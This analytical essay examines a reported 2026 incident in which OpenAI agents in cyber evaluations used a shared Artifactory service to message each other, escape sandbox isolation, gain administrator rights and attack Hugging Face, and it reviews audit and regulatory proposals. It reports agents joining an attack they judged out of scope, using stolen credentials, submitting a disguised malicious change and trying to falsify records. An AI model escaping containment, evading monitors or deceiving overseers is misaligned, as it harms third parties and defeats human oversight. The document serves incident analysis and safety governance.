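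Staff at OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack, the first about six weeks before it happened. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report whom the team told. The model that later drove most of the attack was in training during this period, and OpenAI writes that its agents "had been trained during the window" when the board and the internet route existed.

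On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open connections on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the outage.

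OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 and 6 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new work, restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do and told JFrog about the flaw. However, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant, even though responders had seen it eight days earlier. OpenAI then approved a restart, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

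All of this is documented, and it fits what Vaughan called structural secrecy. Any account of what the leaders would have done with the information is inference. They fixed a software flaw, which was a sensible response to the problem they thought they had. If they had known that agents in separate runs were sharing methods of escape, they might have asked whether it was safe to start tens of thousands more agents before anyone understood this behaviour.

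OpenAI also does not explain why the on-call staff thought a stop was unnecessary, or why the evaluations restarted so soon. A product deadline, a research schedule or confidence in the repair could each be the reason. Production pressure is a plausible cause, but there is no document like the Boeing minutes, which linked the scrutiny of MCAS to training costs.

### The causes in OpenAI's two accounts

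OpenAI's technical report "focuses on the technical lessons", and the company left its handling of such incidents to a separate review that was still under way. The report attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI groups its remedies into four categories: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Only incident response directly concerns how people at the company share information and make decisions.

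OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, is more direct about the organization, stating that weaknesses in escalating early warning signs "also contributed to this incident". The technical report describes a missed opportunity, saying that with the benefit of hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, OpenAI says they "should have", conceding that staff or procedures fell short of a standard.

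The incident response pillar implies a fuller account of the causes than either text gives. OpenAI promises clearer rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These matters were presumably unclear in June and July. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants the activity to continue.

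The most important technical finding is that OpenAI had rewarded an agent that took control of a machine to complete a training task. The agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had more privileges than it should have, and used them to take over the machine and change the time. Rewarding this makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the model.

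Tasks like this one were usually broken by accident. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every task in such a large run is solvable as intended. A faulty task that rewards an escape is a latent condition in Reason's sense, because somebody built it, or failed to check it, long before the model was run in a real sandbox.

### Conditions that weakened more than one layer

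The table lists the safeguards that might have stopped the attack. The failures in the second column are all documented. The last column shows which links between layers are documented and which are inferred.

| Layer | What failed | Condition blamed | Named by | Did it weaken another layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | It rewarded some agents for breaking the limits of their tasks | Faulty training tasks | OpenAI | Inferred: the model applied the same habit to its test sandbox |
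| Separation of agents | Agents exchanged messages through Artifactory | A shared service that does not keep users apart | Wijk and colleagues | Documented: the same service gave a route to the internet |
| Isolation from the internet | Agents sent outside requests through Artifactory | Unknown flaws in a service that had internet access | OpenAI | Documented: flaws in Artifactory also gave agents administrator rights |
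| Production safeguards | Filters, protective instructions and automatic review of risky actions were absent | OpenAI had not extended them to all internal evaluations | OpenAI | Inferred: the same view of internal tests may explain the missing monitoring |
| Monitoring of reasoning | It did not run on these evaluations | Earlier monitoring had concentrated on other uses | OpenAI | Inferred: responders had less evidence to act on |
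| Response to alerts | A run continued on 27 June, and leaders did not learn of the board | Weak escalation of early signs | OpenAI | Inferred: training and testing continued while agents could still escape |
| Hugging Face's own security | Agents used exposed logins and unknown flaws | Weaknesses outside OpenAI | OpenAI | No documented link with OpenAI's decisions |

Artifactory was a common cause of the technical failures. The two safeguards meant to keep agents apart and keep them off the internet both depended on this service, which every agent could reach. The two failures also reinforced each other, because an agent that found a way out could post the method for the others. OpenAI had chosen the arrangement to balance security with usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

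The second common cause is organizational and less certain. OpenAI deliberately switched off its cyber filters because they would have prevented it from measuring how well a model can hack. That reason does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, since a monitor that only reads would not change the scores. OpenAI had monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. A general view that internal tests carried less risk than public products would explain both gaps. In one respect the evaluations were more dangerous than a product, because they gave highly persistent models hacking tasks without the usual restraints.

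OpenAI concludes that security controls must be "independent of one another". Its new design restricts network access at the sandbox and again across the whole cluster, so an agent that defeats the first control still faces the second. This removes the dependence on a single service, but the controls' failures could still be correlated, since one rushed team could misconfigure both. OpenAI acknowledges that gaps often come from human error, from several seemingly unrelated changes, or from staff who lack the security context for a change. Its main response is to have AI models attack the defences continuously, which would find many such gaps but would not identify why staff keep creating them.

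Hugging Face was the layer of defense least exposed to OpenAI's decisions, and it partly worked. Its staff detected the intrusion and cut off access while OpenAI was still unaware of it. They were also lucky that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

### Robinson's account of the culture

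David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, where he helped draft its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In October 2026 he published an essay in the *Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that his central objection is to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he repeated in an NPR interview on 10 October that the culture was broken.

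Robinson places the cause in the organization itself, at the top of Reason's sequence. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports him writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs, and that people should look deeper than specific rules or laws. He wants AI companies to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant layers and slow, careful planning, so that inevitable human error does not lead to disaster. He is therefore asking for both more safeguards, the slices in Reason's model, and a different organization behind them, which is closer to Reason than asking for either alone.

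The Hugging Face attack is one of his examples, but it fits his argument imperfectly. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove it, a research prototype, so iterative deployment in the strict sense was not involved, though the same habit of mind may have been. In early July OpenAI found a problem, fixed the part it could see and continued, and the next problem appeared within hours. Nobody has documented that launch schedules influenced the decision to restart, although evaluations like ExploitGym help OpenAI decide which safeguards a product needs before release.

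Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but thought this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast. If he is right, the pace weakened internal dissent, which is one way a company can correct its other weaknesses. His testimony carries more weight than an outsider's because he supervised so many safety reports, but it is still the view of one person who left.

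OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. The pauses of that summer and autumn support the second claim. But the reply is about the company's willingness to slow down after it recognizes a danger, while Robinson's complaint is about the stage before that, when staff have to notice the danger and persuade somebody to act. The events of 27 June to 7 July support his complaint.

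### Whether the main cause was the model

Someone could accept this whole history and still consider management a secondary cause. On this view, the agents attacked Hugging Face because training had given them a strong tendency to succeed by any available means. Better managers might have delayed the attack, but a model with that tendency would have found another way out.

The agents' recorded reasoning supports this reading. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent first reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The early July repairs also support this reading, since they closed the known routes and agents found new ones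 almost at once.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark and concludes that misaligned models, more than the incident itself, may have been the main reason OpenAI reacted so forcefully.

Similar behaviour at other companies is perhaps the best evidence for this view. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 earlier incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from sandboxes, inventing results or hiding what they had done. If agents from four companies with different managers behave the same way, a shared cause is more likely than four separate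 failures of management.

That shared cause could be the way all of them train models, or something more mundane. ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30% and 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, so any company that ran the benchmark would face the same broken tasks. A common contractor, a popular software package or a copied configuration could also spread one weakness across the industry. Race pressure is another candidate, because it acts on all four companies. The 44 incidents show a resemblance, but to find its source, the companies would have to compare how they had set up the tests.

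Other evidence counts against a fixed motive in the model. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with a task they could finish mostly stayed away from the board, so the decision to run impossible tasks with very large budgets did much to bring out the behaviour. Some agents read the board but refused to take part.

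The tests may have hidden the problem. If at least 30% of the tasks, or about 270, cannot be solved as intended, and models failed on only 198, then they must have got the right answer on some 70 tasks in another way. This inference relies on two estimates that may not be exactly comparable. But Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had found the answer. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate correct answers, which could have earned them full marks without any attack. But they did not know that this check was missing, wrongly expected the scorer to reject their answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

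OpenAI also reran the evaluation with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the number of attacking agents had fallen a hundredfold, there would have been seven instead of 700. That would be far safer, although a single agent found the 14 logins. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made both measurements itself, after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if the response had differed from the one on 27 June.

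The two explanations overlap, because earlier decisions had shaped the model's tendencies. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that training persistent models while the message board was active created "a feedback loop of misaligned behaviors". If so, failing to act on the sighting in late May weakened the training as well as the sandbox. OpenAI's data support this only partly. Serious forms of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one training run, but the overall rate stayed roughly constant, and OpenAI thinks the habit began as a side effect of teaching agents to cooperate through an official tool. Stopping the run in May would probably have made the model less practised without making it harmless.

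Better management could very likely have prevented this attack, since keeping the evaluations stopped on 7 July would have been enough. But it might not have removed the tendency behind the attack, and that tendency might have appeared later in a more capable model. Until developers can train out such tendencies with confidence, the organization decides how much freedom to give a model without anyone knowing how the model will use it.

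### What the investigators were allowed to ask

The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues was independent of OpenAI's, but its scope was narrow. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and the company's planned remedies.

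HFACS, the classification that American naval aviation adopted from Reason's model, helps show what that scope leaves out. The table treats the AI agents as the operators and compares OpenAI's report and the METR inquiry with the fuller investigation that METR recommends after serious incidents.

| HFACS level | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | METR's recommended investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The intrusions, step by step | The attack, the messages and attempts to falsify records | The same, plus whether agents would do worse |
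| Preconditions | Impossible tasks, persistence, tendencies learned in training | Impossible tasks, instructions, influence of other agents | The same, plus the training that produced the behaviour |
| Unsafe supervision | The missed signals, without the reasons for them | Out of scope | Which safeguards were active, and whether planned remedies would work |
| Organizational influences | Unclear decision rights, implied by the remedies | Out of scope | Not among the main questions |

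The classification fits imperfectly because HFACS assumes that the operator is a person. An investigator could also put the on-call responder of 27 June at the bottom level, and the unsafe act would then be the advice to let the run continue. The investigator would look for causes in the responder's instructions, workload and authority, whereas starting with the agent leads to training data and broken tasks. Both searches are legitimate, but outside investigators have so far pursued only the one that starts with the agent.

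METR uses "root cause" to mean the model's motives and the training that produced them. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and could run the models, search the training data and interview staff. These are good questions and within METR's expertise. Investigators could also use the interviews to establish who knew about the message board in May, but they could find the root cause in METR's sense without asking about that.

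The period in scope had a similar effect. OpenAI set it at 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. Most of the human decisions had been made by then, so those records mainly show agents behaving badly. The 27 June alert fell within the period, but the response to it was not one of the seven questions.

Wijk and colleagues describe other limits. The three spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not run the model that drove the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They say they made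 some judgement calls in the drafting partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their substantive claims.

Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse it, and found these tools unreliable and often uncritical. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analysis tool did not make clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators asked a second tool to check, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues warn that their report may therefore present the agents' reasoning too charitably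 or exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. If companies would not grant it voluntarily, the commenter wanted legislation to require it for incidents above a certain severity. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". With so few warnings, it matters that OpenAI's review of its own processes covers the decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July, and that someone outside the company can check its findings.

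## Audits and laws that examine the organization

Six months before the Hugging Face attack, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside experts audit AI developers roughly as accountants audit a company's books. The auditors would test models, read confidential records and interview staff, then publish conclusions that others could rely on. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

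According to a footnote in an appendix on lessons from aviation and nuclear power, auditors should check whether a company's culture "actively seeks out 'latent pathogens' and 'error traps'" before they cause incidents. The footnote borrows its vocabulary from Reason, who called latent conditions resident pathogens in 1990. Error traps are situations that lead one person after another into the same mistake. The auditors would therefore judge how well a company looks for its own latent conditions, rather than look for the conditions themselves. A company could search diligently for untrained staff and bad procedures but leave out the chief executive's launch date because nobody dared to list it.

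### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor describes one part of the company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a company may have a well-protected public chatbot but a riskier internal model, or it may change a filter's settings after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may defend its public service well but leave its model weights exposed. The July attack resembled the first example, because OpenAI's product safeguards were missing from the evaluations in which the agents escaped. An audit of ChatGPT could therefore have been accurate and favourable.

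The proposal has auditors examine models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Governance includes the safety culture, how managers decide on releases, and how clearly the company divides responsibility. Brundage and colleagues use the governance evidence largely to judge how far to trust everything else. If interviews show that staff in one department routinely cut corners, the auditor has a reason to test that department's safeguards more closely. The auditor starts with the organization and looks for the holes in its defenses, as in Reason's account. Brundage and colleagues also link production pressure to a particular safeguard, writing that companies may press safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a release date.

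How much an auditor sees depends on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit aims for. Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs only loosely.

| Level | Duration and cost | Evidence about the organization | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Organization chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice |
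| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Release checklists, escalation logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews in several departments | Problems in teams and records outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any record, decision or relevant employee, internal messages about safety, an assessment of safety culture | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
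| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor at OpenAI in July would have seen who was supposed to report to whom. An AAL-2 auditor who sampled the escalation logs could have discovered that news of the agents' message board had not reached the leaders handling the incident. But OpenAI restarted its evaluations only ten days after the June alert.

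Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing governance and safety culture about once or twice a year because they change slowly. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews. Attitudes may change slowly, but time pressure and workload, which Reason counted among the preconditions for errors, can change within a week. Reviews that follow an event are therefore more likely than scheduled reviews to catch these conditions.

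The scheme includes a formal assessment of culture only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues thought might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon. For the near term, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

Incentives receive even less attention. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to understand the incentives of the people who write a company's documents. Their long list of useful records, which they do not present as complete, includes board minutes and approval emails but not bonus schemes, sales contracts or release targets. An auditor who asked Boeing only for safety records would have missed the most revealing document, a sales contract that penalized the company if pilots needed simulator training.

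### Responsibility and risk culture in the EU Code

European regulators already have a text that deals directly with organizational culture, the July 2025 Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code describes one way to fulfil them. The experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Companies may also show compliance with the Act in other ways.

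The Code's Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains three measures on the organization. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for severe risks into four tasks. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management, and executives are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another senior person, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk management, and an internal auditor or equivalent provides assurance that it is adequate. The person who monitors the risks must not also run the research or product development that creates them. This rule addresses the conflict of interest that arises when a business unit leader both approves safeguards and has a product to deliver.

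Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. In Reason's account, executives divide largely the same resources between production and safety. An appendix to the chapter also suggests that at least 20 working days are adequate for most model evaluations. This is one of the few provisions that would protect a specific safeguard from a rushed schedule.

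Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists some of the Code's examples, including leaders who set a good tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to. The Code also mentions anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The measure does not change companies' duties under whistleblower law.

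These are examples of a healthy culture, and a company can satisfy the measure without adopting all of them. One example is that staff have enough independence to assess risks without bias, which implies that a manager's bonus or impatience could distort a risk assessment. Several later safeguards may then depend on that assessment, as they do in companies' if-then commitments.

### State laws and the White House accord

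American rules cover these points less thoroughly. The table compares two state laws and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 with the European Code.

| Instrument | Organizational condition | Who checks | When it applies | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Unclear responsibility, scarce resources, poor risk culture | The European Commission's AI Office | The Act's rules since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | None for leaving the Code; fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
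| California's SB 53 | Weak internal governance, fear of reporting dangers | The state attorney general | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weak internal governance | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Controls that nobody checks, boards that receive no reports | The company's own team, its board and an outside evaluator | Since 29 September 2026 | None |

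The European enforcement date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. Each company decides how demanding its framework is, so it can comply fully with a weak one. SB 53 does not require an outside audit. California took up outside audits in separate legislation in September 2026.

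The law's reporting channel comes closer to addressing a specific latent condition, because it could help with structural secrecy. Large developers must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. But a quarterly report might have been too slow in OpenAI's case, since less than seven weeks passed between the first internal sightings of the message board in late May and the attack on Hugging Face.

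New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act largely on California's SB 53, but the RAISE Act requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Faster reports help a regulator react, but they are less useful for explaining why the incident happened, because few companies can work out in three days which of their own decisions contributed to it.

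Brundage and colleagues compare the two state laws with the EU Code by the kinds of harm each covers. They conclude that all three fully cover information security, but only the EU Code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour. Their comparison has no row for organizational failure, which is consistent with their view that governance affects every kind of risk. As a result, the comparison does not show that only one of the three instruments addresses culture.

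Six companies signed the White House accord with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that relies on corporate "self-policing". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

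The signatories promise four "layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models and keeps them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. These layers include specific organizational checks rather than safety culture as a whole.

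However, the layers are not independent. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the internal team and the outside evaluator both examine whether controls "are operating as intended". If the company designed the controls to do too little, both can still report favourably. Before the July attack, OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the cyber evaluations. The monitoring had not malfunctioned, so a check of whether it operated as intended could have missed this gap. If both reviews had missed it, the board committee would have received two reassuring reports.

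Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards. They know the most about their systems, so the standards could be good, but the least willing signatory can hold the others back.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord by promising outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began providing it in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) names METR as the first organization to receive this access and commits METR to publishing its risk assessments.

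Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

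Including "practices" could bring organizational causes within METR's scope. An evaluator working in the building might hear that a team skipped a test, and could then look for the record. But members of a risk team may know little about the negotiations over a release date or next year's budget, so an evaluator with the same access may not learn about the decisions at the top of Reason's sequence.

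OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organizations, whose tasks ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
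- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

All four tasks concern models or technical safeguards. None covers how staff escalate a warning or how managers approve a restart, the two things that went wrong between 27 June and 7 July. METR's work on monitoring comes closest, because an evaluator who finds an unmonitored system may ask why nobody monitored it.

Access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seriously hinders the search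 for latent conditions, because an employee who fears a manager's reaction is unlikely to speak once the company knows about the conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that the programme does not fulfil Sam Altman's September promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. If he is right, OpenAI is judging itself by the weaker of its two commitments.

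Even the more generous arrangement at Anthropic may have too few people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and contrasts it with the large resident teams that examine big banks. Krell's company sells security services, which may influence his view, but the investigators of the July attack had a similar problem with the volume of transcripts. METR says its report will describe the limits of its scope and access, so readers will know what still needs to be examined.

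### Investigations that a company cannot decline

An embedded evaluator works at a company that has chosen to admit one, but an accident investigator with the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board would not need the company's permission.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) writes that evaluation researchers, security staff and infrastructure operators each saw part of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face attack and treated it as a different kind of problem. Singh wants evaluators to be able to investigate company decisions without losing access when their conclusions are unwelcome. He also wants OpenAI's safety team to combine other departments' findings before a restart, be able to withhold approval, and record the reasons for its decision. Later investigators could check such a record, but there is none for 7 July.

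The most advanced official proposals focus more on routine testing and verification than on accidents. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent verification, a provision OpenAI endorsed in September.

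A court may obtain the relevant records first. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". He describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are accusations by a lawyer with a strong incentive to present the company's culture as badly as the facts allow. But if the case goes ahead, the state can demand emails and minutes, the kind of evidence congressional investigators used to connect Boeing's sales aims to its safeguards. A settlement could keep most of that evidence private.

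### Whether anyone can measure culture

Boeing's case also provides some evidence that a survey can detect a bad culture. In the 2016 survey, employees who checked designs for the regulator reported undue pressure, and Brundage and colleagues add that 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The first 737 MAX crash came two years later. The survey had measured a relevant condition in time, but it did not prevent the accident.

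Surveys at other companies may work less well. Employees who fear retaliation may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, so companies with the worst cultures can get misleadingly good results. An average can also hide problems in a small team. If 95% of 1,000 employees feel free to speak, the other 50 could include everyone who responds to security alerts. A rise in reports through a reporting channel is also ambiguous, because it may mean that staff have begun to trust the channel or that the company has become more dangerous.

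The best-known public comparison is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Its 2025 editions graded companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. The indicators for that area covered each company's legal structure and mandate, whether it published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy was, and how the company had treated people who raised concerns. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

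That result illustrates an objection to the index. Publishing a policy usefully lets outsiders criticize it, but does not show that employees rely on it. A year later, the warnings about the message board failed to reach OpenAI's leaders through ordinary channels. Another objection, from Brundage and colleagues, is that the index depends partly on experts' subjective judgements. Those experts may know things that are not public, which can make the grades more accurate but harder for others to check. The indicator on companies' records is probably the most informative of the four because it concerns behaviour, but it can include only cases that become public.

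There are also too few frontier developers to test whether a culture score predicts accidents. With perhaps ten companies and a handful of serious incidents, almost any ranking could appear to work or fail by chance. Auditors can avoid part of this problem by measuring narrower conditions, such as how many days pass before a responsible executive learns of an alert, how much of its requested testing time a team received, and how many times managers overruled a safety objection. Each measure concerns an identifiable safeguard that a company can improve without first agreeing on what culture is, though none measures culture as a whole.

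### Auditors who depend on the company

In financial auditing, the company under examination pays the examiner, which can discourage the examiner from reporting problems. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen would have put both sums at risk by reporting a serious problem. Companies that choose their auditors can also look for lenient ones.

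Brundage and colleagues accept the objection and propose remedies. An auditor's payment should never depend on the audit's result, lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and no client should provide so much of an audit firm's income that the firm fears losing that client. In finance the usual limit is 10% or 15%, but they admit this may be impractical for an AI auditor with few possible clients. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. They wanted progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026 because the way audits are paid for would become harder to change as the industry grew.

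Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access and may soften its criticism to be invited back. Mandatory audits would help, because the company could not end them in response to criticism. A rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing would also help. Under this rule, an auditor draws a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

In the earlier example of a company with five layers, an auditor under the same pressure as everybody else at the company resembles a sixth layer of the same kind and cuts the probability of joint failure by less than half. An auditor who is unaffected by the pressure and misses a problem 10% of the time cuts that probability to a tenth of its previous value.

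An audit can also remove the bad organizational condition, but only if the company acts on the findings. If the audit detects the condition 80% of the time and managers correct it in a quarter of those cases, the condition occurs 8% of the time instead of 10%, and the probability that all five layers fail drops from 0.0050 to 0.0040. If managers correct it every time the audit detects it, the probability drops to 0.0010. In this example, the authority to compel a correction matters as much as the auditor's skill, which supports the demands for a safety team or regulator that can withhold approval.

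### Box-ticking

An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a company has a chief risk officer, a whistleblowing policy and a board committee. In the fictional story by Hendrycks and colleagues, the company had a chief risk officer, but the other executives overruled every warning. Such indicators also become less informative once companies know that auditors will check them, because a company may hold safety meetings just to have minutes to show.

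Auditors reply that good audits don't work this way. Brundage and colleagues want standard requirements for evidence, so that results are comparable, but would let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope when something looks wrong. Their model is penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system creatively and combine small weaknesses instead of working through a checklist. An organizational equivalent might be to follow one real alert through the company and ask each person who handled it what they knew and what they were afraid to do. Brundage and colleagues also want a public body to inspect the auditors.

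Experience in finance only partly supports this reply. The United States created such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that its inspections have repeatedly found audits that followed procedures but risked missing larger problems. Inspection can therefore reveal box-ticking without ending it. But those findings exist only because somebody inspects the auditors, and nobody can yet produce comparable findings about audits of AI companies.

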